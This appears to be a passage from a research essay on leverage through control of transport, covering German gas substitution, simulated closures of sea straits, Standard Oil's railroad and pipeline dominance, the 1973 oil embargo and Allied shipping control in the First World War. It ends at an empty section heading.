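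### German gas: a forecast that met reality

In spring 2022, Germany was considering an embargo on Russian gas, which had made up about half of its supply before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The main question in the dispute was whether firms could replace gas as an input. If every firm needed gas in a fixed proportion to its output, losing 30% of the gas would stop 30% of production. If firms could adapt even a little, the loss of production would be far smaller.

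*What If?*, a March 2022 paper by Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists, estimated that stopping Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5% to 3% in the short run. Bachmann and his colleagues varied the elasticity of substitution to represent shorter and longer adjustment periods, as Elliott and Jackson note. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such calculations. Martin Brudermüller, then head of the chemical company BASF, warned that an embargo could destroy the German economy. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, put the possible loss at up to 12% of GDP.

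Germany did not impose the embargo, but Russia reduced its deliveries in steps from June and shut the main pipeline at the end of August. Two of the original forecasters, Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick, reviewed the outcome with Georg Zachmann in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries and cut its gas consumption by about 20%. Industry cut consumption by 26% and households by 17%. Output in energy-intensive industries fell a lot, but industrial production as a whole fell only slightly, and the country had a mild recession.

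Moll, Schularick and Zachmann concluded that the critics had underestimated substitution, particularly through imports of products that take a lot of gas to make. A chemical company could buy ammonia abroad and keep the later stages of its production going without finding a replacement for gas in making ammonia.

Two of them had taken part in the debate they were judging. The actual cut came months later than the one in their forecast and happened in stages, which gave Germany time to fill its gas storage and arrange other imports. Even so, the outcome was much closer to their forecast range than to a collapse. This is good evidence against assuming that the immediate damage from a missing input would last all year.

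Germany's experience is less reassuring about a party that controls transport, because the replacement gas and the imported ammonia reached Germany by pipelines, ships and ports that Russia did not control. Russia's decision is another reason not to read too much into the ratio of losses. It cut Germany off even though, in the trade-power simulation, Russia would lose a larger share of its output than Germany would if trade between them stopped completely.

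### Closing a strait

Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, adapt the trade-power simulation to study the closure of sea routes. They close twelve straits and canals, one at a time and then in groups, and estimate the losses of 87 economies or groups of economies. Their data are for 2019 and cover only inputs to production, so the estimates exclude goods bound for households.

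If ships can take another route, the simulation reduces trade by the extra distance as a percentage of the new voyage. A route that lengthens from 8,000 to 10,000 miles loses 20% of its trade. In the simulation, closing the Strait of Malacca costs only 0.17% of world GDP, because the detour through nearby Indonesian straits is short. The Strait of Hormuz has no detour, and closing it costs about 2.8% of world GDP, although the inputs that pass through it are worth only about 1%.

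At all twelve passages, the economies that mainly export through the passage lose a larger share of GDP than those that mainly import through it. The ratio of exporters' losses to importers' losses, measured as shares of GDP, ranges from 1.3 at the Danish Straits to 35 at the Kerch Strait. At Hormuz, exporters lose about 25% of GDP and importers about 5%.

Buyers do better in the simulation, even though its rules don't favour them, because they usually have suppliers on several routes, whereas an oil exporter may send most of its exports through one strait. At Hormuz, the exporters lose 15.9% of GDP directly, and knock-on effects bring this to about 25%. The importers lose only 0.56% directly, but the shortage of oil and gas disrupts so much of their production that their total loss is nearly ten times as large.

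Control of transport may give more leverage over sellers than over buyers. A magnet supplier threatens people who need magnets, but whoever controls an oil-exporting country's only port threatens the exporter's income, and perhaps its government's budget. For the same reason, a country that closes the strait it exports through would be among the main losers, unless it can let its own ships pass.

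Controlling more passages does not always add much leverage. The Suez Canal and the Bab-el-Mandeb strait lie on the same route between Asia and Europe, so closing one already stops or diverts almost all the trade that closing the other would. Closing Hormuz, Suez and Bab-el-Mandeb together costs 3.00% of world GDP, while the losses from closing each separately add up to 3.35%. For three East Asian passages with separate detours, the combined loss is 0.36%, close to the 0.37% sum of the separate losses.

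In theory, closing two passages together can do more damage than the sum of closing each alone, if both carry the same input to the same buyer. Joint threats over substitutes have the same effect in the economic models. The effect is tiny in these groups because the passages seldom carry a large share of the same buyer's supply of the same input. It would matter much more if one party controlled nearly all the routes.

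These estimates are not forecasts, because the simulation leaves out emergency oil stocks, price increases that reduce demand, and extra use of the pipelines that bypass Hormuz. Veetil and Vemmarath find that allowing for those pipelines would reduce the Hormuz loss by up to half. They regard their figures as upper bounds in these respects, though leaving out consumer goods makes the figures too low.

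### Cutting one country off from everyone

When Bhattathiripad and Veetil simulate cutting off trade between two countries, each country keeps its other 78 partners and can turn to them for supplies and customers. Their model can also handle groups of countries, and they use it to study coalitions that imposed sanctions, but their rankings come from pairs. A controller of global logistics could stop or ration one country's trade with all its partners at once. For the target, this would be more like the closure of a strait that its trade passes through than the loss of one partner.

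Veetil and Vemmarath point out that Saudi Arabia loses 0.15% of its output on average when the trade-power simulation cuts its trade with one partner, but about 23% of GDP when they simulate closing Hormuz. Part of the gap arises because the closure affects many partners at once, but the losses from all 79 separate cuts add up to only about 12%. The comparison is rough because the two simulations use different years and different measures of output, but rerouting probably explains much of the remaining difference. A Saudi exporter that loses Japan can sell more to India, but not if the ships to India can't leave either.

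The cost also depends on who imposes the cut. In the trade-power simulation, some of the displaced trade can return across the sanctioned link. Veetil and Vemmarath defend this for sanctions because two countries that both lose heavily have a reason to agree on exemptions or tolerate evasion. Two countries on either side of a closed strait cannot reopen it by bargaining with each other, so in the maritime simulation the displaced trade has to find an open route. Closing Hormuz costs 2.83% of world GDP in that simulation, but would cost 1.01% under the sanctions rule. A logistics controller that stood between two willing trading partners would be closer to the closed strait, although it could offer to reopen the route in return for a concession.

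The focus on pairs therefore makes the target's loss, and hence the leverage of a global controller, look smaller than it would be. The bias is probably large for a small target, because the target would lose its alternative trading partners while the controller would lose little more than in an ordinary bilateral cut. Rationing could increase the controller's leverage further. The simulated cut stops trade in both directions and in every industry, but a controller that needed the target's copper could keep buying it and withhold only spare parts for the target's power stations.

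The controller's own loss might also rise a lot if the target is large. Brunei's trade in inputs through Hormuz is worth less than 1% of its GDP, but the country loses 16% of GDP in the simulated closure because the Asian refineries and power companies that buy its oil and gas run short of Gulf supplies and produce less. Cutting off a country the size of Japan would similarly hurt its customers and suppliers everywhere, including those the controller depends on. The simulations of single pairs capture only the knock-on losses that follow from one broken relationship.

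## Historical cases of companies that controlled transport: Standard Oil and the 1973 oil embargo

The simulated trade cuts are possible only if someone can stop or redirect the goods. Private companies in the oil industry have twice done this on a large scale. In the 1870s Standard Oil, a refining company from Cleveland, Ohio, used its control of railroads, tank cars and pipelines to take over most American refining. In 1973, Arab governments cut oil production and refused to sell to countries they considered friends of Israel, but Western oil companies decided where most of the tankers went and sent the embargoed countries oil from elsewhere.

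### A refiner and three railroads

The Commissioner of Corporations, who ran a federal investigation of Standard Oil, concluded that the company's power rested mainly on transport. Standard never owned most of the wells. In 1904 it refined more than 84% of the crude oil that went through American refineries but owned only about a sixth of the supply, according to a summary of the investigation in the newspaper article *The Oil Trust Violates Law* (1907).

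In the 1870s most American crude came from western Pennsylvania, and the Pennsylvania, Erie and New York Central railroads competed to carry it to the East Coast. *The Rise and Progress of the Standard Oil Company* (Montague, 1904) describes how railroad agents met every year to agree on freight rates and then broke the agreement to win traffic. A railroad has to pay for its track whether or not its trains are full, so each was tempted to undercut the others.

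Refiners in Cleveland could also ship by lake and canal, so the New York Central had to offer them low rates to keep their business. Railroads often gave discounts as *rebates*, refunds of part of the published rate. Standard received rebates from 1868, according to *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane, 2012). In some later years it also received *drawbacks*, payments on oil that its competitors shipped.

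### The South Improvement Company

In January 1872 the three railroads signed a contract with a group of large refiners called the South Improvement Company. John D. Rockefeller, the head of Standard, and four associates held 900 of the company's 2,000 shares. The refiners promised to send 45% of their oil over the Pennsylvania Railroad and to split the rest equally between the other two. In return, the railroads would pay them rebates on their own oil and drawbacks, which were payments for each barrel that other refiners shipped.

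Crane illustrates the terms with a published rate of $2.00 a barrel. A member would get back $0.50 on each barrel it shipped and another $0.50 on each barrel an independent refiner shipped, so it would earn more when its rival shipped more. If the two shipped equal amounts, the member's net cost would be $1.00 a barrel and the independent's $2.00.

The railroads also promised to hand over the waybills for all the oil they carried, and to raise or lower their rates as far as they legally could to protect the company from competition. The members would therefore have been able to see their rivals' shipments and make them more expensive. This is an early version of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon and chokepoint effects.

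The South Improvement Company's plan collapsed before the company had shipped any oil. The Observatory's *The Oil War of 1872* recounts that one Cleveland shipper's rate rose without notice in February from 35 to 65 cents a barrel. Oil producers held a mass meeting and refused to sell crude to the company, whose favourable freight rates were useless without oil. The railroads cancelled the contract on 25 March, and the Pennsylvania legislature revoked the company's charter in April.

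Standard gained from the plan anyway. In 1871 and 1872 it bought all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries. Its lawyers later argued that a contract that never took effect couldn't have driven anyone out, and that some of the purchases had begun before it was signed. Crane replies that the parties had settled the terms by late 1871, that rumours were circulating, and that Rockefeller cited the rebates and drawbacks when he urged rivals to sell. Montague puts more weight on overproduction, which had already made refining unprofitable. The threat and the overproduction probably both mattered, because a refiner that was losing money had less reason to wait and see whether the threat was real.

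### Cars, pipes and tanks

The railroads soon went back to giving special rates to large shippers. Montague puts Standard's share of refining at 4% in 1870. With its allies, it had more than half by 1874 and 95% by 1879.

Standard Oil also put pressure on a railroad by withholding its freight. In 1877 the Pennsylvania Railroad helped an allied pipeline and tank-car company, Empire Transportation, move into refining. The other two railroads urged Standard to stop shipping over the Pennsylvania, and it did. The Pennsylvania carried oil at 8 cents a barrel below cost to win business, but gave up after seven months. Under the settlement, Standard and its pipeline company bought Empire for $3 million, and Standard divided the oil traffic among the railroads in fixed proportions. This gave Standard more say over who used the Pennsylvania's rails to carry oil, even though the railroad still owned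 them.

By 1879 Standard Oil owned or leased almost all the oil cars on the three railroads, and it had bought 26 pipelines. The Observatory's *The Fight for the Seaboard Pipe-Line*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of the company, quotes testimony from Josiah Lombard, an independent refiner in New York. He said his firm's supply of cars fell in 1878 from 12–15 a day to one or two. A vice-president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told him that Standard had about 500 loaded cars standing at Philadelphia and Baltimore. When Lombard and other refiners offered to supply their own cars, the railroad's president refused.

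Lombard was an interested witness, but Montague, who is far more sympathetic to Standard, describes an allocation rule that would have had a similar effect. Because Standard shipped at least 90% of the region's crude, it could demand that share of the railroad's cars, even though it had many cars of its own. Montague thinks the railroads were within their rights, but allocating transport by past shipments makes it very hard for a small rival to grow.

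Producers also depended on Standard's pipelines and storage tanks. When new wells filled the tanks in 1878, Standard's pipeline company accepted only oil for immediate shipment, and producers had to sell at a discount. Montague says the shortage of tanks was real and that the company spent millions building more. But the producers bore the loss because they had no other way to ship their oil, much like the exporters behind a closed strait in the maritime simulations.

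### The Tidewater pipeline

A group of producers tried to escape Standard's arrangements with the railroads by building a pipeline. In 1879 their company, Tidewater, began pumping crude 109 miles across the Alleghenies to a railroad outside those arrangements. Nobody had previously pumped oil more than about 30 miles. Tarbell reports an engineer's estimate that a pipeline could carry oil to the coast at a cost of about 17 cents a barrel, compared with 35 to 45 cents by rail. Independent refiners had been paying the railroads well over a dollar.

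Standard had already tried to stop the project by buying exclusive rights of way across Pennsylvania, but Tidewater found a gap. Once the oil was flowing, Standard bought or leased nearly all the refineries that had agreed to take it. The railroads cut their rate for Standard's crude to 20 cents and later to 15 cents. The president of the railroad that served Tidewater blamed Standard for these cuts, but Henry Flagler, a Standard executive, said the railroads had insisted on them. Standard also built its own pipelines to the coast, and investors allied with it tried to take over Tidewater's board, but a court stopped them.

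In October 1883, Standard Oil and Tidewater agreed to divide the pipeline business, with 88.5% for Standard and 11.5% for Tidewater. Tidewater's pipeline had ended the railroads' control of long-distance crude transport within a few years, but Standard had moved from controlling railroad traffic to owning pipelines. Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative provider with 10% of a market can protect buyers from much of a dominant group's pressure. Tidewater had slightly more than 10% but protected hardly anyone, because it had agreed not to compete for the rest.

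### Where did Standard's power come from?

Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that Standard Oil enforced a cartel among the railroads. The railroads all profited from high rates, but each could gain more by secretly undercutting the others. If one carried more than its agreed share, Standard moved some of its own shipments to the others, so cheating brought no extra traffic. Standard could do this only if it shipped most of the oil, so the railroads helped it buy other refineries and charged the remaining independent refiners more. On this account, Standard had no separate market power in refining, and it lost its power over prices whenever the railroads' agreement broke down.

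The 1877 settlement fits this account well, as does Lombard's testimony that the Pennsylvania's vice-president called Standard the only party able to keep peace among the railroads. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls Granitz and Klein's theory dominant, though he considers Standard's success poorly understood.

Others see the rebates as a reward for efficiency. One railroad claimed that a reliable 60 carloads of oil a day would let it run whole trains of oil cars, cutting the round trip between Cleveland and New York from 30 days to 10 and the equipment it needed from $900,000 worth to $300,000. *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly* (Klein, 2012) discusses a recent version of this argument by Michael Reksulak and William Shughart, who hold that the railroads were merely sharing such savings with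 their customer.

Crane accepts that the savings were real but finds no evidence that the rebates were in proportion to them. At first, Standard could not fill 60 cars a day without oil from other refiners. The drawbacks are even harder to explain as a reward for efficiency. On independents' oil that passed through Standard's warehouses, the New York Central paid Standard 18 cents a barrel for handling, plus a tenth of what it would have charged to ship Standard's own oil. The second payment did not depend on how long the oil stayed in the warehouse. Efficiency explains why the railroads wanted a large, regular customer, but not why Rockefeller worked to stop them from offering discounts to anyone else.

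Scholars also dispute whether Standard Oil practiced predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out a competitor and then raising prices. The government accused Standard of doing this in more than a hundred local markets. In *Predatory Price Cutting*, McGee (1958) reviewed the trial record, found no case of it, and argued that Standard had bought its rivals instead. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* still relies on his findings. In *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, Leslie (2012) objects that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs and sometimes dismissed an accusation merely because a Standard employee had denied it.

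Who is right matters little to the question of leverage. Selling below cost is expensive for a company with most of the sales. Discrimination in freight rates was a much better way for Standard to hurt its rivals, because it raised their costs while lowering Standard's own.

### Common carriers and the break-up

The main legal remedy was to treat transport companies as *common carriers*, which must serve all customers on reasonable terms without favouring any. Railroads already had such duties, but enforcement was weak. Congress banned discriminatory railroad rates in 1887, and in 1903 it made shippers liable for accepting them. According to *The Oil Trust Violates Law*, Standard still obtained secret and sometimes open advantages after the old rebates ended, and in practice it refused to run its pipelines as common carriers.

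The Hepburn Act of 1906 extended common-carrier duties to interstate oil pipelines and gave regulators power over their rates. Standard's pipeline companies had often insisted on buying a producer's oil before moving it, and then claimed to be carrying only their own goods. In 1914 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act applied to them anyway. Pipeline owners could still discourage outsiders by accepting only very large shipments.

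The government also sued Standard in 1906. The Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, lists about 70 companies and partnerships and seven individuals as defendants. In 1911 the court ordered the group broken up, and it became 34 separate companies. Standard's share of refining had already fallen from 95% to 84% by 1904, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same refineries.

These remedies came more than 30 years after the South Improvement Company, and they were possible only because American courts could reach Standard's pipelines, refineries and officers. No single court would have that reach over a controller whose ships, ports and software were spread across many countries.

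### How the oil companies redirected supplies in 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab oil producers agreed to cut production. Several also banned exports to particular countries, above all the United States and the Netherlands. The cut reduced the world's oil supply, and the producers used the bans to try to control which countries went short.

The bans could work only if other oil did not replace the missing Arab oil. Suppose two countries each import 120 barrels a day, half from Arab producers and half from elsewhere. The Arab producers stop selling to the first country but continue to supply the second. If nothing else changes, the first country has 60 barrels and the second has 120. But a company that supplies both can send 30 of the second country's non-Arab barrels to the first, which leaves each with 90. Total supply is still 60 barrels lower,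 but the targeted country is no worse off than the favoured one.

The international oil companies did roughly this. The Harvard professor Robert Stobaugh analysed the results in detail and, according to the journalist Anthony Sampson, concluded that in the Netherlands the companies had "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent". A US Senate subcommittee on multinational companies also examined their conduct, using the Federal Energy Administration's *U.S. oil companies and Arab oil embargo, international allocation of constricted supplies* (1975). According to an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, most consumer governments came to accept that the companies had made reasonable efforts to spread the shortage evenly.

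The British government did not want the shortage spread evenly. Sampson describes a stormy meeting on 21 October at which the prime minister, Edward Heath, told the heads of Shell and BP not to cut Britain's supplies. The companies refused to give Britain special treatment, so owning nearly half of BP did not give the government control over where the company sent its oil.

CIA (1973) estimates from mid-December show how much the allocation could matter by comparing each region's shortfall under the Arab producers' formula with its shortfall if all importers except the United States shared the loss equally.

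| Importer | Shortfall under the Arab formula | Shortfall with equal sharing outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 13% |
| Western Europe | 18% | 13% |
| Japan | 6% | 14% |
| Others | 6% | 9% |

The American figure is the same in both columns because the CIA assumed a fixed loss. Measured against normal demand, it was 17%, since the country had expected to run short that winter even without the embargo. In these forecasts, Western Europe as a whole would have lost a larger share than the embargoed United States even under the Arab formula. Equal sharing, which the companies considered fair, would have more than doubled Japan's shortfall.

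American policy probably added to the shortages that the embargo caused. According to Time's *Facing the Shortage Alone*, oil unloaded in the United States had to be sold at controlled prices, while the same cargo could fetch much more in Europe or Japan. The economist Alan Greenspan told the magazine there was considerable evidence of fairly large diversions. Refineries with plenty of crude also had to sell some of it to competitors at controlled prices, which reduced their incentive to import more.

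### What the embargo achieved

The threat of an embargo did not deter the United States from sending arms to Israel. According to an abstract from the Middle East Studies Association, the Nixon administration had received numerous warnings but interpreted talk of an "oil weapon" as emotion or domestic politics. A threat gives no leverage if the target does not believe it, however much damage it could do.

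The cuts had some political effect. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo* says that European countries and Japan tried to distance themselves from American policy in the Middle East. The CIA's *International Oil Developments* (1973) reported on 21 December that European leaders could not agree on joint measures, even though Western Europe had not yet been severely affected.

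The Arab producers tied the end of the embargo to American efforts to make peace, which gave Washington another reason to broker talks. In January 1974, Israel and Egypt agreed to separate their forces, and in March most of the producers lifted the embargo on the United States. They did so even though Israel had not met their original demand to withdraw from all the territory it had occupied in 1967.

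The economic effect was much larger. The price of oil rose from about $3 to nearly $12 a barrel, according to Wikipedia's *1973 oil crisis*. The production cut contributed to the rise, as did the price increases that the Persian Gulf producers, including Iran, imposed on the oil companies. Every importer had to pay more, whatever its policy towards Israel. The ban on selling to particular countries added little to the increase, though it shocked Americans who were used to cheap and plentiful energy.

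### Why it matters who allocates transport

The Arab governments could decide how much oil left their wells but not where the rest of the world's oil went. To enforce the bans, they would have needed the companies to stop replacing Arab oil with oil from Iran, Venezuela or Nigeria. Standard Oil, by contrast, owned little crude but could make it expensive for rivals to transport theirs. If one party had controlled both Arab production and the world's tankers in 1973, it could have imposed a far deeper shortage on the Netherlands without cutting total production further.

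The companies had good reasons not to use their position this way. They had refineries, customers and legal obligations in many consuming countries, and oilfields in the producing ones. Spreading the shortage evenly was the easiest policy to defend to all these countries. A controller with less to lose there might choose differently, and so might a government that could command ships directly, as the Allies did in the First World War.

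Control was also divided in both cases. Standard needed the railroads' cooperation until it had its own pipelines, and the Pennsylvania Railroad fought it openly for months. In 1973 several companies had to make similar decisions about cargoes, and people at each knew what was happening. If software made those decisions, a common-carrier rule would still help, but only if regulators could inspect how the software ranks customers. Investigators needed years to document railroad discrimination even when it took the form of payments between companies.

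The oil companies lost much of their control over oil supplies after the embargo. Producer governments took over most of the companies' oilfields in the Middle East during the 1970s and sold more of the oil themselves, which left the companies with less to redirect in a later crisis. Consuming countries set up the International Energy Agency in 1974, with emergency stocks and a plan for sharing oil, so that they would not have to rely on the companies to distribute it.

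## Historical case of governments that controlled shipping: the Allies in the First World War

The British government could not direct BP's oil in 1973, but in 1917 it took command of almost the entire privately owned British merchant fleet. With France, Italy and later the United States, it used this fleet and the supply of coal to other countries' ships to influence what much of the world imported.

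The main insider's account is *Allied Shipping Control* (Salter, 1921). Arthur Salter was Britain's director of ship requisitioning and chaired the committee of officials that ran the joint Allied system, so he was partly judging his own work.

### From ships to cargoes

The British Empire owned about half of the world's larger merchant ships in 1914. The British government requisitioned them, which meant hiring a ship at a fixed official rate whether or not its owner agreed. It first took ships for the armed forces and food supplies, then in 1917 decided to requisition the rest. Freight rates on the open market rose to as much as six times the official rate.

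Cheap freight did not by itself lower prices. If the government had requisitioned the ships that carried oilseeds and let merchants use them at the official rate, the merchants could have sold the oilseeds at the same price as before and kept the saving. To pass the saving on to buyers, the government had to control the oilseeds too. This was one reason it went on to buy and distribute wheat, wool, leather and metals. By the end of the war, five departments controlled well over 90% of British imports.

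### Coal, insurance and blacklists

Britain could not requisition a Norwegian ship at sea without breaking with Norway, but it could refuse the ship coal. Britain and its allies controlled nearly all the coaling stations on the route from Europe to Asia and most of those in the eastern Atlantic. Under one arrangement, a neutral ship had to make two voyages of a kind the Allies specified. In return, it received coal for those two and for a third voyage to any destination, provided it did not help Germany. Officials tracked the ships and refused coal to any that broke the agreement.

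Coal gave the Allies no power over ships that stayed in port. When Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in 1917, many neutral owners preferred to keep their ships at home. Ships could also find coal in American and Japanese waters, though Salter thought few would move there because the routes in those waters already had enough ships.

Britain also used insurance to control shipping. From August 1914 the state carried most of the war risk on British ships in its insurance scheme, on condition that they followed the Admiralty's instructions about routes and ports. British insurers could not cover trade with the enemy, so a neutral owner who wanted a London policy had to avoid that trade.

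Britain also used blacklists to put pressure on firms ashore. From 1916 it published a "Statutory List" of companies in neutral countries and barred British subjects from dealing with them. A listed merchant in Buenos Aires could lose his British suppliers, bank and shipping line at the same time. After Britain added more than 80 American firms in July 1916, Congress gave the president powers to retaliate.

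### Rations for neutral countries

In the first months of the war, many supplies still reached Germany through neutral ports. Stopping only the cargoes bound for Germany would not have been enough, because a Dutch farmer, for example, could feed his cows on imported maize and sell the cheese to Germany.

From 1915 the Allies rationed imports to neutral countries near Germany. Officials worked out what each country had imported and consumed before the war, and let in only enough for its own needs. Neutral governments then had to ration their own people. The Allies also bought goods, including the Norwegian fish catch, to keep them from Germany.

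According to Salter, high prices in Germany drew rationed goods out of neutral countries despite export bans, which was part of the reason some neutral populations suffered more than the Allied ones. He thought the blockade shortened the war but would not say how much it contributed to Germany's defeat.

### The Netherlands

The Netherlands needed grain from overseas, but it bordered Germany, which could threaten to invade. Early in the war, a private Dutch company, the Netherlands Overseas Trust, guaranteed to the Allies that the goods it imported would not go on to Germany, so the Allies did not have to police every Dutch merchant.

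By 1918 the Allies also wanted Dutch ships. Dutch ships able to carry nearly 500,000 tons of cargo were lying idle in American ports, because of the submarines and because Germany was pressing the Dutch government not to let the Allies use them. In January, negotiators reached a provisional agreement. According to a British note published by the US State Department, most of these ships would each make one round trip outside the submarine zone, chosen by the American authorities.

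The agreement soon ran into trouble. The State Department's *The Taking Over of Dutch Ships* records that the Dutch asked for grain in advance and that Britain made new proposals on 8 March and set a deadline. On 20 March President Wilson authorised the seizure of Dutch ships in American ports, and Britain took those in British ports.

The Allies relied on the "law of angary", which they interpreted as allowing a country at war to take any property on its territory, even a neutral's. The Dutch foreign minister, Loudon, called it the "so-called" right of angary in *The Netherland Minister of Foreign Affairs (Loudon) to the British Minister*. According to his letter, the British justified the seizure by saying that the Dutch had delayed ratifying a fuller agreement and that Germany's attitude had made the provisional one unworkable.

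America gained the use of about half a million tons of shipping and Britain about half as much. If these figures refer to carrying capacity, as the estimate for American ports does, the ships made up roughly a third of the pre-war Dutch fleet. The Allies paid for them, and Salter doubted that the owners were very sorry. He also suggested that the Dutch government, which was under German pressure, may have found it convenient to say it had no choice.

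Before the Allies seized the Dutch ships, they could offer the Netherlands grain and threaten to withhold it, but Germany could threaten something worse. The Allies got the ships only because they were already in Allied harbours and other crews could sail them. Seizing a machine would not give the same control if its maker could disable it from abroad. Even after the seizure, the Allies had to bargain for further Dutch sailings. The State Department's *Assurances given to the Netherland Government against further requisitioning of ships* shows that these involved exchanges of ships and safe-conducts from Germany.

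Denmark gave in without having its ships seized. The State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1918* records that American negotiators insisted on using chartered Danish ships in the war zone and that Denmark agreed on 18 March, two days before Wilson's proclamation.

By the end of the war, about half of the neutral shipping in use was working for the Allies.

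### Fitting imports to ships

Germany retaliated by attacking the ships. Britain lost an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 and 80 a month in the first half of 1917. Salter believed that, without naval convoys and strict control of supplies, the Allies might have had to abandon a large part of their military effort that winter.

At a conference in November 1917, the Allies decided to set up the Allied Maritime Transport Council. Some delegates wanted an international board with full power over a common pool of ships. The conference rejected this because Britain and America would not risk being outvoted on how to use the ships that carried their food and armies.

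The Council instead worked through the governments. Each country listed the imports it wanted. Committees of specialists, eventually 20 of them, compared the lists for goods such as wheat, wool and steel, and tried to agree on a joint programme. The Council's staff then compared the total with what the available ships could carry. If the total was too high, the committees had to make cuts. Each government gave the orders to its own ships.

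In March 1918 the Council first compared imports with shipping capacity and found 10 million tons more imports than the ships could carry. Closing the gap would have required additional ships with a capacity of 2.2 million tons in continuous use. By April the Council had reduced the shortfall only to 8.5 million tons, because new military demands kept replacing the imports it cut.

In August, the food specialists asked for 27 million tons for Britain, France and Italy, 4.5 million more than in the previous year, according to the American delegates, Stevens and Rublee, in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*. At its next meeting, the Council assigned more ships to the American army at the expense of European imports, as the State Department's *Third meeting of the Allied Maritime Transport Council, August 29–30* records. In September, the Council gave the committees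 a common measure for judging their requests by telling them that cutting 5,000 tons from a supply programme would allow 1,000 more American soldiers to reach France.

### How ships gave influence over consumption

Early in 1918 Britain agreed to provide any ships France and Italy lacked to carry their agreed shares of wheat. If France used one of its own ships for a less important cargo, Britain had to find another for French wheat. Britain therefore made its help conditional on being satisfied with how France and Italy used their ships and organised their supplies. It never formally enforced the condition, but Salter says British pressure led both countries to cut their import programmes.

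This influence extended to Italy's coal supply. Italy produced almost no coal and had imported 11 million tons in 1913. In 1917 it imported about 440,000 tons a month and kept consumption near 600,000 by using up its stocks. Early in 1918 it asked for 800,000 tons a month and said it needed at least 690,000. Allied officials settled on 600,000, so Italy's railways and factories had to manage with less than the stated minimum.

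The Allies delivered almost the whole amount over the next eight months. To save shipping, they sent some of the coal from French mines by rail and promised France British coal in exchange. But British mines could not supply enough, and French ports and railways could not handle all that arrived. France's coal imports fell from around 1.5 million tons a month in 1917 to an average of about 1.37 million, even though the Council had found enough ships.

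The system was most developed for food. The table shows how much of each country's requirements the Allies had arranged to ship for September to December 1918.

| Country | Cereals | Other food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 114% | 105% | 110% |
| France | 110% | 81% | 98% |
| Italy | 104% | 60% | 95% |

Salter presents these figures as a success, and the overall shortages were small. But Britain, which supplied the extra ships, was the only country to receive more than it had asked for in both categories. Four months is too short to show that Britain favoured itself, since the timing of shipments could explain some of the difference.

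### Who could refuse

The Council could not overrule a member government, and it gave direct orders only to about half a million tons of chartered neutral shipping. The historian Henderson nevertheless writes that about nine-tenths of the world's ocean shipping came under its control. That can be true only if "control" includes influence over the governments that gave the orders. In the sense used here, those governments controlled the shipping, and the Council helped them coordinate.

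The Council depended on consent, as American refusals confirm. The State Department's *Representation of the United States on the Allied Maritime Transport Council* records that the United States would not join a plan to redistribute chartered neutral ships through an Allied committee. The United States did not agree to submit its import programmes to the Council until the autumn of 1918.

But a British refusal mattered more than an Italian one. Only Britain used fewer ships than it had and lent the rest, so it could enforce a programme it considered reasonable by withholding them. Salter acknowledges that everyone knew this, though Britain seldom had to say so. *Experiments in international administration* (2015), a study of his political thought, links his later theory of how officials from different governments could work together to his experience on the Council. The theory emphasises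 cooperation, but the Council's record also depended partly on Britain's spare ships.

### Dependence on America

Until America entered the war in April 1917, the Allies' main difficulty was paying for supplies. Many of these came from America, so the Allies had to be careful about interfering with American trade. Once America joined, its credit largely solved this problem, but ships remained scarce.

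The Allies had hoped for American ships as well. In late 1917 they asked for enough to carry 500,000 tons immediately, rising to an average of at least 1.25 million. After the German offensive of March 1918, however, America had to send twice as many soldiers as planned and needed its ships to supply them. From April to June about 638,000 American soldiers embarked for Europe, more than half of them in British ships. That autumn the Council was lending cargo ships to the American army.

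Salter expected the real test of the system to come in 1919, when Britain and America would both have had ships to lend and neither could have settled a dispute alone. The war ended before then, but he was confident that the system would have coped.

### Did Britain plan a faster attack?

The blockade took nearly a year to become effective. In *Planning Armageddon* (2012), the historian Nicholas Lambert argues that the Admiralty had planned to use Britain's dominance of shipping, insurance, banking and telegraph cables to bring about a rapid economic collapse in Germany. On his account, the government approved the plan before the war and began to carry it out in August 1914, but soon drew back because the measures were hurting British business and antagonising neutral countries, above all the United States.

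John Coogan (2015), in *The Short-War Illusion Resurrected*, calls this plan a myth and disputes Lambert's reading of the documents. Salter's account fits Coogan's view better than Lambert's, since Salter says that peacetime arrangements assumed a war between armed forces, not whole populations. But Salter used only information of a kind already published, so his account is weak evidence about secret plans.

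Britain had the strongest hold on world trade of any country. If Lambert is right, it abandoned its fastest method of economic attack because it could not bear the harm to itself and its relations with neutrals, whereas Coogan's account implies that it never had such a method ready. Either way, no one found out whether a rapid attack would have worked.

### How many people it took

The Council itself was small, with eight members at most. A committee of four officials, the Executive, ran its daily business. About 30 other officials attended the first meeting. These numbers don't include the ministries that did most of the work in each country, the specialists on the 20 committees, or the several hundred firms and individuals that owned British cargo ships.

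The officials also needed good information, which they often lacked. Gay (1918), in *George I. Gay, Commissioner, Planning Division, to Raymond B. Stevens*, admitted that the American Shipping Board had no statistical staff comparable to England's. Figures for stocks were nearly always inaccurate, according to Salter, and departments tended to ask for a little more than they needed. Officials learned from experience how much to discount each request, a skill that any AI system doing their job would also need.

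People outside the Council could hold up its work without challenging its authority. After the German offensive in March 1918, British miners rushed to join the army, and for every man called up, one or two more insisted on leaving with him. This reduced the coal available for France and Italy. In 1919, slow work in the ports and congestion on the railways reduced the amount that ships could carry by more than 30%. Salter reckoned that restoring the port conditions of 1913 would have helped more than getting back every ship the Germans had sunk.

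### The end of joint control

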